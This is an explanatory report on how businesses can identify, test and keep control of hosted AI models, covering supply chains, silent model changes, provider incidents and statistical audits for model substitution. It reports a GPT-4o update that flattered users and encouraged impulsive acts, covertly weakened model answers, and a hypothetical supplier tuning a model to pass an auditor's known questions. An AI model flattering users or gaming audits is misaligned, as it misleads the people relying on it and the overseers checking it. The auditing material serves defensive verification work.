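# How organisations can verify and keep control of the AI models they build on

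## What a company depends on when it builds on someone else's model

Most companies that put artificial intelligence into a product build on a model that another company trained. Developing a leading general-purpose model from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts. Often the company that trained the model, or a third one, also runs it. This saves the firm money and time, but makes it answerable to its own customers for a component that it did not make, often cannot inspect and may lose access to. Verifying such a model means establishing what it is and how it behaves from better evidence than the supplier's word. Keeping control of it means being able to limit, replace or undo what it does.

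### Models, prompts and agents

A modern AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from learned numbers rather than hand-written rules. It passes text, images or sound through layers of simple calculating units. The learned numbers, called *weights*, set how strongly each unit affects the next. During *training*, the developer runs examples through the network, and software adjusts the weights after each error to bring later outputs closer to the target. The first stage of training uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model for a particular use, for example on a large collection of radiological images. It changes the weights, so the result is strictly a different model.

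Once training ends, the weights normally stay fixed while the model answers requests. The input varies, and the end user never sees much of it. A *system prompt* is a standing instruction that a company places before the user's words, such as "You work for a shoe shop; never promise a refund." Rewriting it changes the answers immediately, without any training. Suppliers also add filters that block some requests, settings that control the length or randomness of answers, and searches through stored documents. The *serving configuration* is everything that shapes an answer: weights, system prompt, filters, settings, software and hardware.

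An *agent* is a model run by software that passes its output to tools such as a web browser, a file system or another program, feeds the result back to the model, and repeats this with little human oversight. An agent's mistakes can be harder for a buyer to correct than errors in text, because a wrong payment, for example, may have left the account before staff notice it.

### One request, step by step

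An online shoe shop, invented for this example, runs a support assistant on an *open-weight model*, one whose weights anyone may download and run under a licence. The shop reaches the model over the internet. A shopper tells the assistant that her boots came in the wrong size.

In the first step, the shop's own software looks up the order record and combines it with the system prompt and the shopper's message into one request. It adds the name of a model and sends the request to an *endpoint*, the network address that accepts requests for that model. The shop controls every part of this step and can log it.

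In this case the endpoint belongs to a *reseller*, an intermediary that passes requests on to companies that run models. One reseller, OpenRouter, reports handling 100 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a month across more than 60 such companies. Under the default rules in OpenRouter's *Provider Routing*, its software chooses a company for each request. It compares real cost, speed, spare capacity, failure rates and the quality of tool calls, then picks at random, favouring the companies that do best on these measures. If the request fails, the software tries another company. Later messages in a conversation go to the same company only while its stored copy of the earlier text remains usable. Two shoppers who ask the same question in the same minute may therefore get answers from different companies' machines.

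The shop can control much of this choice. OpenRouter lets customers name the only companies they accept, set the order in which those companies are tried, or forbid fallbacks. Customers can also filter by *quantization*, which means storing weights with fewer digits to save memory and money, and which can change a model's answers. Some intermediaries offer far less assurance. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) reports an audit of three unofficial resellers that advertised access to well-known closed models. Answers from some of their endpoints suggested that a different model was being used.

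The request now reaches an *inference provider*, a company that runs its own or someone else's model and sells the answers. This company holds a copy of the weights and chooses the serving software, chips, numerical precision and filters. It may also depend on its own suppliers. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) reports that in December 2025 a monitoring system flagged a change at the inference provider Parasail, whose staff confirmed that they had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

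Then the model computes the answer, one token at a time. Its developer shaped that answer more than anyone else by training the weights, but takes no part in the exchange and may not know it happened. With a *closed model*, by contrast, the weights stay with the developer or approved hosts, customers reach the model only over a network, and the developer is often also the inference provider.

The answer returns by the same route. If the assistant is an agent, the output may be an instruction to issue a refund, which the shop's software either carries out or rejects. The shop therefore controls both ends of the path, while the reseller, the inference provider and the developer each control part of the middle. This division is usual. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) starts from the fact that each party can generally see and control only the components it manages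 itself.

Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, mapped such links using more than 13,000 public documents and found about 9,700 organisations. They call one organisation "upstream" of another if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI work. They prefer to call the supply chain a network, since the same firm may be upstream in one relationship and downstream in the next. Their map leaves out private deals, so it understates the number of links. They drew it because whoever controls a scarce input, such as access to a model, gains power over those who need it, including buyers.

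### Five ways to obtain a model

The arrangement determines how much of that power a supplier holds. In the table, "customer" means the company that buys or adopts the model.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who can update them | Who can switch the service off | What the customer can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model from its developer | The developer | The developer | The developer, on its own decision or under a government order | Its own requests, the answers, and whatever data and documentation the developer supplies |
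| Closed model through a cloud company | The cloud company, with the developer's consent; the developer keeps the original | The developer issues new versions and the cloud company installs them | The cloud company; the developer, by withdrawing the model; a government | Its own requests, the answers, and both firms' documentation |
| Open-weight model on another firm's servers | The host, and anyone else who has downloaded them | The host, for the copy it runs | The host, or a reseller in between | The published weights, but not the copy that answers |
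| Open-weight model on the company's own servers | The customer | The customer | The customer | Weights, serving software, settings and logs, but seldom the training data |
| Finished product with an unnamed model | The vendor, or a supplier the customer may never have heard of | The vendor or that supplier | The vendor, or a supplier behind it | The product's behaviour and whatever the vendor discloses |

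Using a model through a cloud provider gives a company some distance from the developer in terms of confidentiality. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers models through a service called Bedrock. After a developer delivers a model to Bedrock, AWS copies the developer's software into accounts that its own team runs. The developer cannot enter those accounts, so it sees neither prompts nor answers.

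A company that builds on someone else's model also depends on that model staying available. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, but not yet to the three big cloud platforms. Its name and weights were the same as in June, but Anthropic had changed how it was served. A new safety filter flagged more harmless coding requests than before, and the software now notified the user of each blocked request and sent it to an older model, Opus 4.8.

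Public contracts give buyers little protection against changes to a model or its withdrawal. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) examined the terms and documentation of five developers and one host in October 2026. No contract guaranteed that a particular model would stay stable, and all of them let the supplier change or discontinue the service. Notice periods for retiring a generally available model ranged from none to six months, and they appeared in documentation that the supplier can edit at any time. Large customers may negotiate better terms in private contracts, which Facchini could not see.

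Fine-tuning a closed model still leaves it under the supplier's control. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) cites two firms that fine-tune OpenAI models on their own legal data. The customer contributes data and expertise, while the supplier provides the base model and the training hardware. The fine-tuned model then runs as an online service, so the customer cannot move it elsewhere despite having paid for it.

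A company that builds on an open-weight model still depends on a host if it runs the model on someone else's computers. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* compared hosts of one such model, Kimi K2, in November 2025. The pattern of answers changed at nearly every check of the host DeepInfra, but at no check of the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer. Hardware and workload can cause such variation, so the result doesn't prove that DeepInfra swapped the model. It does show that a customer can't tell which model a host is actually running just by studying the published weights.

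A company that runs the weights on its own servers avoids this doubt, and nobody can recall its copy. But it has to run the machines, and it has to install any fix itself because the developer cannot update copies it does not hold. The company also cannot learn everything about the model from its weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that most so-called open-source models come without their training code or data.

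A company that buys a finished product knows the least about the model it depends on. The vendor may be using any of the other four arrangements, and may switch between them without telling anybody.

### Loss of control, and four questions to ask

Writers on AI safety use "loss of control" to mean several things. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses it more broadly, for systems whose behaviour developers can no longer reliably predict or steer. A policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called the term poorly defined, and taken literally it covers even a chatbot that gets around one of its guardrails.

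For a company that builds on someone else's model, it is more useful to define loss of control narrowly, as losing the ability to know, predict, limit or reverse what the model does in the company's own systems. This can happen without an AI escaping human control. On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic and the US government had firm control of Fable 5, while the businesses whose products ran on it had none. The loss can also be partial, because a company may know exactly which model it uses and still be unable to keep access to it.

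Four separate questions follow from the definition:

1. Which model is this?
2. What was it made from? The answer may include earlier models. A developer can fine-tune an existing model, or use *distillation*, which means training a new model on the outputs of another.
3. What will it do, including in conditions that nobody has tested?
4. Who can change or withdraw it?

Answering one of these questions seldom answers the others. A company that runs open weights on its own servers has almost completely settled the first and fourth, but it may know little about the second and still needs testing to answer the third. A bank that has tested a closed model at length has a partial answer to the third, but only for whichever model was running during the tests. Suppliers often confuse these questions in their assurances, as when a vendor answers a question about behaviour by naming a reputable developer.

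### A file has a fingerprint, a hosted model has a name

Engineers answered the first question long ago for ordinary software. A *hash* is a short string of characters that a standard calculation produces from a file's contents. Changing a single bit of the file changes the hash, and by design it is extremely hard to construct a second file with the same hash. Anyone with the file can repeat the calculation. Programmers therefore record the exact version and hash of each outside component in a "lockfile", and their tools reject a component that does not match. The hash identifies which component a test result or security warning is about, but does not show that the component is safe.

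A company that runs its own open-weight model can use the same method on the file of weights, but it must separately keep the serving software and hardware unchanged, because they can also affect the output. The customer of a hosted model has no file to hash. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, point out that a public model name only routes a request to a service, which assembles its configuration when the request arrives. The supplier can replace the weights, system prompts, document search, misuse filters, settings, serving software or hardware without changing the name.

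Model names work somewhat like the version labels in Git, which most programmers use to track versions of their code. A Git "branch" is a name that moves forward as the code changes. A "tag" marks a release and should stay fixed, although its owner can move it. A "commit hash" is computed from the content, so it cannot be moved to a different version. Model suppliers offer rough equivalents of branches and tags. An *alias* is a model name that may point to newer versions over time, and a *snapshot* is a dated name that the supplier intends to keep fixed. A customer of a hosted model cannot compute an equivalent of the commit hash.

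Ristea and Mavroudis define the missing property formally. Let *i* be an identifier, such as a model name, and let *C* be the set of circumstances in which somebody wants to rely on it, such as a span of time, a region or a group of users. Write *r(i; c)* for the configuration that the name leads to in one circumstance *c*. The name has *referential stability* over *C* if *r(i; c)* is the same configuration for every *c* in *C*. They call a claim about a model "bound" if the name it uses leads to a configuration, and always the same one, wherever people mean to use the claim. An unbound claim may have been true of the system that the testers reached, but nobody can later work out from the name which system that was. A company that tests a hosted model on Monday and relies on the results on Friday assumes that *r(i; Monday)* equals *r(i; Friday)*, which it cannot check from the name.

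## How a hosted model changes while its name stays the same

Suppliers constantly change hosted models but seldom rename them. Customers would welcome many of these changes, but some have made answers worse for weeks.

### What changes, and why

The deepest change a provider can make to a model is to replace its weights, and it can do this without changing the model's name. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT, its chat application, in May 2024. Over the following year it released five major updates there, all under the name GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Each update involved a new round of *post-training*, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves towards users.

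A system prompt takes minutes to rewrite, which makes it convenient for urgent repairs. In Anthropic's tests before release, Fable 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models had. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that updating the system prompt of claude.ai, the company's own chat site, largely dealt with the problem, while a fix in training would have to wait for later models. A business that calls the same model through an endpoint writes its own system prompt, so it presumably doesn't get this repair.

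Filters can change just as fast. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, changed its safeguards two days later, and changed them again when it brought the model back on 1 July.

Precision, software and hardware are harder to separate, because engineers tune them together. Anthropic runs its Claude models on three families of chips, made by Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and each needs its own optimisations. The company aims for answers of equal quality on all of them, but the arithmetic isn't identical. A small difference in rounding can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice.

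Suppliers also reroute requests when something breaks. In July 2026 an upstream provider began returning errors for the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, and GitHub (2026) told users of its coding assistant that it was automatically rerouting requests for that model.

Ristea and Mavroudis treat this routine maintenance as the normal way in which a model's name comes to refer to a different system. They add that the configuration can vary between customers on the same day, because suppliers release changes to some users first, run trials on others, and apply different rules by country or account. They also describe a hostile case, in which a supplier tunes a changed model so that it still gives the expected answers to an auditor's known questions. None of the incidents below involves such tuning.

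Suppliers should not freeze every model, because a frozen model keeps its faults, including security holes in its filters. Ristea and Mavroudis accept that how stable a model should be depends on what people use its name for. A casual user may be happy with a name that always leads to the newest version, but a bank that has tested a model for a particular task needs to know when to test again.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

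OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was markedly more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. By Sunday OpenAI's staff could see that something was wrong, and late that night they changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday they started restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

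In less than a week, users of "GPT-4o" could get the old model, the new model, the new model with a revised system prompt, and the old model again. During each rollout, two people could get different versions at the same moment. Some users had received the new version even earlier, because OpenAI tests candidate updates on a small share of users.

The model's flattery came from how OpenAI scored its answers during post-training. Software rates the model's answers, then adjusts the weights so that highly rated answers become more likely. For this update, OpenAI had added a rating based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. People sometimes click thumbs-up because an answer agrees with them, and OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main rating, which had been limiting flattery.

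OpenAI's own checks did not stop the release. Its standard tests looked good, and users in the small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. So a supplier can test an update in good faith and still miss the property a customer cares about. The customer could run its own test, but only if it knew the model had changed. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. It has since promised to announce even subtle changes to the models in ChatGPT.

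OpenAI's account covers only ChatGPT and does not describe any change to the endpoints that businesses call. A company whose staff use ChatGPT at work could still be affected.

### Anthropic's serving faults of August 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) attributes several weeks of degraded answers to errors in the company's serving infrastructure alone, with no retraining involved. It also states that Anthropic never lowers quality because of demand or server load.

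The first fault sent requests to the wrong servers. From 5 August, Anthropic's software directed about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for an upcoming version that could accept much longer texts. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, and the share grew, reaching 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The software also tended to keep a conversation on the server where it began, so some customers had bad results repeatedly while others saw nothing wrong.

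The second fault began on 25 August, when engineers installed a faulty setting on servers with Google's chips. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, and a few people who asked questions in English got answers containing Thai characters. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

Numerical precision contributed to the third bug. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the serving software picks one of the likelier tokens at random. Anthropic's models are too large for one chip, so the probabilities are spread across many chips and have to be combined into a single ranking. The model calculated its probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, had converted some steps to 32-bit calculations to save time. Two steps could therefore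 give different results for which token was most likely, and that token was sometimes dropped from the list.

Anthropic had worked around one symptom of this in December 2024. In late August 2025 its engineers installed what they believed was a proper fix and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a deeper fault. A shortcut for finding the most likely tokens sometimes returned completely wrong ones, but only for certain model configurations and *batch sizes* (the number of requests a chip processes together). The same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time. Anthropic eventually replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation. This fix also changed the model's output slightly, and the company advised that a few customers might need to readjust one of their settings.

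Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not open an investigation until late in the month. Its tests had not detected the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations its engineers could read. The symptoms also differed between platforms, so the complaints did not suggest a single cause. If the company that runs the servers needed weeks to find these faults, a customer who sees only the model's answers is unlikely to diagnose one, though it may well notice that something has changed.

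In a similar dispute in 2026, developers complained that unannounced changes to Claude Code had made it worse. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Anthropic denied being secretive, and said that the problems had specific technical causes and that it had documented these in full and fixed them.

### Requests that another model answers

Developers have also begun to redirect requests on purpose, mostly for safety. OpenAI judged GPT-5.3-Codex, released in early 2026, to be its first model with a high capability for cyberattacks. It therefore added classifiers, programs that sort requests by type, to detect suspicious activity. They send risky requests from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says the classifiers may also catch legitimate work.

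OpenAI began rerouting requests before it notified users. When it wrote that document, only a test version of one Codex program displayed a message, and the others were to follow within days. One customer who had chosen GPT-5.3-Codex noticed on 12 February that it had become slower and felt different. He switched on detailed logging and found that gpt-5.2-2025-12-11 was listed as the model that had answered. He posted the log entry on the forum Hacker News, in *Ask HN* (2026). Businesses that call the model through an endpoint should instead receive an error code when a request is blocked, according to an OpenAI rule that a user quotes in the developer forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*.

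Fable 5 raised a more difficult problem, because at first no log could have shown the change. Anthropic didn't want to help other companies build leading AI models, so it made the model less useful for tasks such as designing AI chips or the systems that train large models. It wrote in the original system card that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*). Fable 5 would still answer under its own name, but less well. Anthropic listed three possible methods: altering the prompt, fine-tuning a small set of weights, and using *steering vectors*, which are numbers added to the network's internal calculations to push its output in a chosen direction. It expected the safeguards to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

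Anthropic had disclosed the practice in a 319-page document, but it did not disclose when it applied the practice to a particular request. An AI company evaluating Fable 5 for its own engineers might have measured a weakened model without knowing it. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers objected within hours, including some who usually side with Anthropic on safety.

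Anthropic apologised and gave its reasons, which *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces. A visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because people can probe it for weaknesses. A hidden one can target a narrower set of requests, so Anthropic could release the model sooner and block less harmless work. The trade-off is real, but customers bear the disadvantages of the hidden safeguard and cannot measure them. Anthropic switched to visible blocking, with the older model Opus 4.8 as the substitute.

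The current rules are much more open. Under Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a request that triggers a filter returns a refusal, with a category such as "cyber" where one applies. Customers can choose to have a second model answer instead, either naming up to three acceptable substitutes or leaving the choice to Anthropic, whose recommendations change over time. The response always names the model that answered.

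After a switch, the software may send later messages in the same conversation straight to the substitute model for about an hour. Those replies lack the marker that accompanied the first switch, so the customer's program has to read the model name on every reply to detect the substitution.

When a request to Fable 5 is blocked, Anthropic's own apps switch to another model by default, and a label shows which model answered. At launch the substitute was Opus 4.8, but Anthropic later began sending blocked requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 5.

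### Three tasks that need a stable name

Ristea and Mavroudis call the rule that maps names to configurations a *resolution*. A resolution may map a name to no configuration at all, as when a supplier has retired a model. Referential stability depends on the name, the resolution and the circumstances together, so the same name may be stable enough for a week-long experiment but too unstable for a year-long contract.

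The definition splits any test result into two claims. The first is that some configuration had a certain property, such as refusing 98% of dangerous requests. The second is that people who use the model's name later will reach that configuration. A good test supports only the first claim. If the second is false, the result is unbound, however careful the test was. Ristea and Mavroudis examine three tasks in which this causes problems.

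Evaluations are hard to repeat when a model can change while its name stays the same. If one team publishes a model's refusal rate and another gets a different figure, the first result may be wrong, the teams may have measured differently, or the model may have changed in between. The second team cannot tell which explanation is right. A name that always referred to the same version would rule out the third. Researchers who had studied GPT-4o's personality in ChatGPT shortly before 24 April 2025 faced this problem.

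An auditor often examines a model before release and certifies that it meets some standard. Buyers then need to know whether the released model is the certified one, and whether it remains so. If they cannot tell from the name, the auditor must either repeat the audit on a fixed schedule, even if nothing has changed, or treat every later answer as possibly coming from an uncertified system. Ristea and Mavroudis cite Grok, xAI's model. In late December 2025, reports emerged that it could produce sexualised images of minors, and regulators in Europe and the United States took action. It remains unclear which version produced the images and which one xAI released to fix the problem.

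The results of testing a model on its developer's service might not apply to the same model bought from a cloud company, as Anthropic's routing fault shows. At its peak, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests on Anthropic's service, 0.18% on Amazon's and less than 0.0004% on Google's. Anyone who tested the model through Google in the last days of August 2025 would have learned little about the fault on Anthropic's service.

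### What OpenAI's fingerprints recorded

Some suppliers attach information to each answer that might help users detect a change. The most detailed example that Ristea and Mavroudis found is system_fingerprint, a short code that OpenAI returns with answers from one of its older interfaces. OpenAI says the code identifies the backend configuration that served the request, and advises developers to treat a new value as a sign that the underlying system has changed.

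The two researchers collected 69,600 of these codes between 11 March and 10 May 2026. They tested six model names, two aliases and four dated snapshots. In each round, they sent the same prompt 100 times to one name. Each name received about two rounds a day, or 11,600 requests in total. They fixed the *seed*, the number that starts the random choices, and set the *temperature*, which controls the amount of randomness, to zero. Every request came from one account at one network address in the United States. Everything on the customer's side that could legitimately affect the code therefore stayed constant, so any variation had to come from OpenAI's side.

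| Model name | Type | Distinct fingerprints | Share of the most common one |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | Alias | 223 | 7.2% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | Snapshot | 163 | 8.4% |
| gpt-4o | Alias | 137 | 10.4% |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | Snapshot | 37 | 18.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | Snapshot | 129 | 10.2% |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | Snapshot | 77 | 14.8% |

Even the steadiest snapshot produced 37 different codes. No code accounted for more than 18.8% of the answers under any model name, so two answers picked at random from the same name would have had different codes more than 80% of the time. A company that followed OpenAI's advice literally would have received alerts almost constantly.

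The codes still seem to reveal a good deal about which model a request reached, but very little about whether that model's surroundings have stayed the same. The alias gpt-4o shared 121 of its 137 codes with the August 2024 snapshot, which fits OpenAI's documentation that the alias led there. Codes from the May and November 2024 snapshots of GPT-4o never appeared under any other name. The alias gpt-4.1 shared 156 of its 223 codes with its own snapshot. The other 67 are harder to interpret. The alias may sometimes have led elsewhere, or the sample may have missed some rare codes.

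Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that none of the six names was stable enough and that the fingerprint field cannot serve as a reference. The second conclusion is well supported, but the first goes somewhat further than the data, because their definition counts a name as unstable only if it leads to *materially* different configurations. A changed fingerprint shows that something in the backend differed, but not that the weights did. Nor does it show that the answers differed, since they analysed only the codes and not the text that came with them. OpenAI has never publicly explained exactly what makes a code change, so many of the 223 values may have stood for groups of machines with trivially different software.

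A customer who wants to know whether a model's behaviour has changed therefore needs to run statistical tests on the model's answers or obtain hardware-backed proof of what the server loaded. OpenAI now marks the fingerprint field as deprecated in its documentation and omits it from its newer interface.

### What version names and retirement dates promise

Suppliers mainly address this problem by offering dated snapshots. In 2023 OpenAI made an unusually clear commitment about its snapshots, which a user quotes in the developer forum thread *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*: "we won’t make changes that impact the outputs". The current wording is softer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that snapshots let customers lock in a version so that performance and behaviour "remain consistent", but lists only one name for the model, gpt-6-astra, which has no date. Customers can't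 tell from such a name whether it is a snapshot or an alias.

A model name without a date can still refer to a fixed snapshot. AI API Radar, an independent site that tracks AI services, describes claude-fable-5 as one. But Anthropic changed the safeguards around that model twice within a month, so a fixed snapshot evidently does not fix the whole serving configuration. At best it fixes the weights, and as the previous section noted, none of the public contracts that Facchini examined guarantees even that.

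An alias gives a weaker guarantee than a dated snapshot, and it can be hard to find out later when the alias changed. In the forum thread *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a developer asked when gpt-4o started pointing to the August 2024 snapshot. The reply listed the snapshot each alias pointed to but gave no dates. A company that needs this history should record the model name returned in every response from the start.

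Retirement dates are the firmest commitments in the documentation. OpenAI commits to at least six months' notice for generally available models, at least three months for specialised variants, and perhaps two weeks for previews, unless safety or legal compliance requires faster action. It emails customers who are using a model, and their software can look up the shutdown date automatically. OpenAI gave exactly six months' notice for the GPT-5 snapshots that it will shut down on 11 December 2026.

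These rules can also change while a customer depends on them. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Deprecations* did not list image models among those with three months' notice, and in June OpenAI had given six months' notice for several of them. By November OpenAI had added image models to the three-month group, and on 10 November it announced that gpt-image-2, whose snapshot dates from April 2026, would shut down on 10 February 2027. The recommended replacement for GPT-5 also changed between August and November, from gpt-5.6-sol to gpt-6.1-sol, so customers who had begun testing the first may have had to start again.

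The retirement date also depends on where a company gets the model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but left it available to developers. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its cloud, scheduled standard GPT-4o deployments to retire on 31 March 2026, with automatic upgrades from 9 March, according to Change Radar's *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*. An automatic upgrade keeps the customer's application running but replaces the model the customer tested.

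Retirement also affects old test results. Under Ristea and Mavroudis's definition, a result becomes unbound when the model name it cites no longer points to a model. This will soon happen to their own results. OpenAI scheduled one of the four snapshots in their study to close on 23 October 2026. On 14 October it announced that the other three would close on 14 January 2027, giving three months' notice without saying why it gave less than six. After the January closure, nobody will be able to repeat the measurement through OpenAI's standard service.

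## Testing from outside which model answers

Customers who cannot look inside a provider's server can still send it questions, and several research teams have built tests that compare the answers with those of a trusted copy of the model. The tests are mainly designed to detect *model substitution*, which means serving a different model, or a cheaper version of the same one, under the advertised name. An audit usually costs less than a dollar and needs no help from the provider. The better tests detect a complete swap almost every time, but they do much worse when a provider reroutes only some requests, stores the right model at lower precision, or recognises the test.

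### Two samples and one question

Models generate each token partly at random, so a single answer is weak evidence of which model wrote it. Testers instead look at how often each answer comes up. *P(y | x)* is the probability that the trusted copy gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, and *Q(y | x)* is the same probability for the endpoint. The *null hypothesis* is that *P* and *Q* are equal for every prompt in the test, and the alternative is that they differ for at least one. Testers cannot observe either probability directly and have only a sample of answers from the trusted copy and the endpoint.

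Samples vary by chance, so every such test is sometimes wrong. The *false-alarm rate* is the probability of flagging an honest endpoint. Testers usually limit it to 5%, so a company that checks an honest provider every week should expect two or three false alarms a year. *Power* is the probability of flagging an endpoint that does differ. It rises with the size of the difference and with the number of answers sampled, which the customer pays for.

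An alarm means that the two sources of answers differ, but a hidden system prompt, an unusual temperature or a software fault can set one off even when the weights are exactly as advertised. A pass means that the tester found no difference with the prompts and number of answers used.

### Comparing answers character by character

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, gave the problem this form. Their test lines up two answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which both have the same character. It then averages this similarity over pairs of answers from the trusted copy, over pairs from the endpoint, and over mixed pairs with one answer from each. The test statistic, the *maximum mean discrepancy*, is:

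(similarity within the trusted sample) + (similarity within the endpoint's sample) − 2 × (similarity across the two)

Suppose two answers from the same source match at 12 of 50 positions on average. If mixed pairs also match at 12, the statistic is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0, and the test detects no difference between the two sources. If mixed pairs match at only 9, the statistic is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6.

To find out whether 6 is large, the tester can pool all the answers, then divide them at random into two groups and recompute the statistic, perhaps a thousand times. The recomputed values show how large the statistic tends to be by chance alone. The tester flags the endpoint if the original value exceeds 95% of them.

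In simulations, Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia, ten times each. The test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized models and against watermarked ones, whose text carries a hidden statistical pattern. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It caught every complete swap between models except for some pairs within Meta's Llama family, where its power fell to about 75%.

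In summer 2024 the team tested 31 commercial endpoints, run by nine companies, that served four of Meta's open-weight Llama models. They flagged an endpoint only if its output differed from that of Meta's published weights at both full and 16-bit precision. Eleven endpoints failed. Amazon's Bedrock and the search company Perplexity had the most failures, and Perplexity failed every test. The answers it served under the name Llama-3 8B differed from those of Meta's version about as much as the answers of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model, did.

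The eleven failing endpoints did not necessarily run the wrong model. For example, Perplexity's sample answers were less varied than the reference, which a changed sampling setting could explain. But only two of the nine companies had disclosed any optimisation that alters answers, so most customers of the failing endpoints had no way to know about such changes. Liang co-founded one of the companies tested, Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

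### Ranking one answer among a hundred

Customers rarely send the same prompt ten times, so a provider could notice it. Zhu, Ye and colleagues designed a test that sends each prompt only once (*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, 2025). It works only for open-weight models, because the tester must run a trusted copy of the model.

1. The tester takes 100 prompts from real conversations and sends each one to the endpoint once.
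2. The trusted copy answers each prompt 100 times on the tester's own machine, at no charge from the provider.
3. The tester scores every answer by how unexpected its words are to the trusted copy. At each position the copy ranks all possible next tokens from most to least likely, and the score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens in the answer.
4. The tester places the endpoint's answer among the 100 local ones. If it scores higher than 37 of them, its rank is 0.37. A random number settles ties.

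If the provider is honest, the endpoint's answer is one more draw from the same source as the 100 local answers, so it is equally likely to take any rank among them. Over many prompts, the ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1. A different model tends to produce tokens to which the trusted copy assigns low probability, so its ranks cluster towards one end.

The Cramér–von Mises statistic, a standard formula, measures how uneven the ranks are. When the *n* ranks are sorted from smallest to largest, the *i*-th one, *r(i)*, would be at (2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) if they were perfectly even. The statistic adds up the squared gaps between these ideal positions and the actual ones, then adds a small constant, 1/(12*n*). The test raises an alarm if an honest provider would produce a total this large less than 5% of the time.

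Zhu and colleagues simulated providers that replaced between 0% and 100% of their answers with those of a quantized copy, and averaged the test's power over these shares. For three small models quantized to 4 bits per weight, the average was between 0.39 and 0.64, higher than the character comparison's in every case. At 8 bits, the average for two of the three models was 0.05, no better than the false-alarm rate, and the character comparison did only slightly better.

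The team also tested live services. Llama endpoints at two hosts, Nebius and Novita, clearly differed from the reference under both tests. The character comparison flagged a Mistral model on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in every trial, but the rank test seldom did. The service was dropping the space at the start of each answer, which moved every later character by one position. When the researchers put the space back, the discrepancy largely disappeared.

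### Why a tenth of the traffic is hard to see

A dishonest provider can reroute some requests to a cheaper model and leave the rest alone. If it reroutes 10%, the probability that 29 requests in a row all reach the right model is 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%, so a batch of 29 has a 95% chance of containing at least one rerouted answer. Testers need hundreds of requests rather than 29 because they can't reliably recognise a rerouted answer on sight, since most look ordinary and some genuine answers look strange.

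Honest providers also change a model's answers by choosing different temperatures, discarding unlikely tokens, penalising repetition and inserting default system prompts, mostly without documenting it. A fair test must therefore check whether the answers fit at least one legitimate way of serving the model, which statisticians call a composite null hypothesis. Mei, Tian and colleagues built such a test in *API-TAIL* (October 2026).

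The test runs the claimed model locally and uses its token probabilities to measure how surprising each returned answer is. The surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, so unlikely tokens score high. For each answer, the software adds up the difference between the actual and expected surprise at every token, then divides the total by its standard deviation. The claimed model would seldom write an answer that scores above 3.

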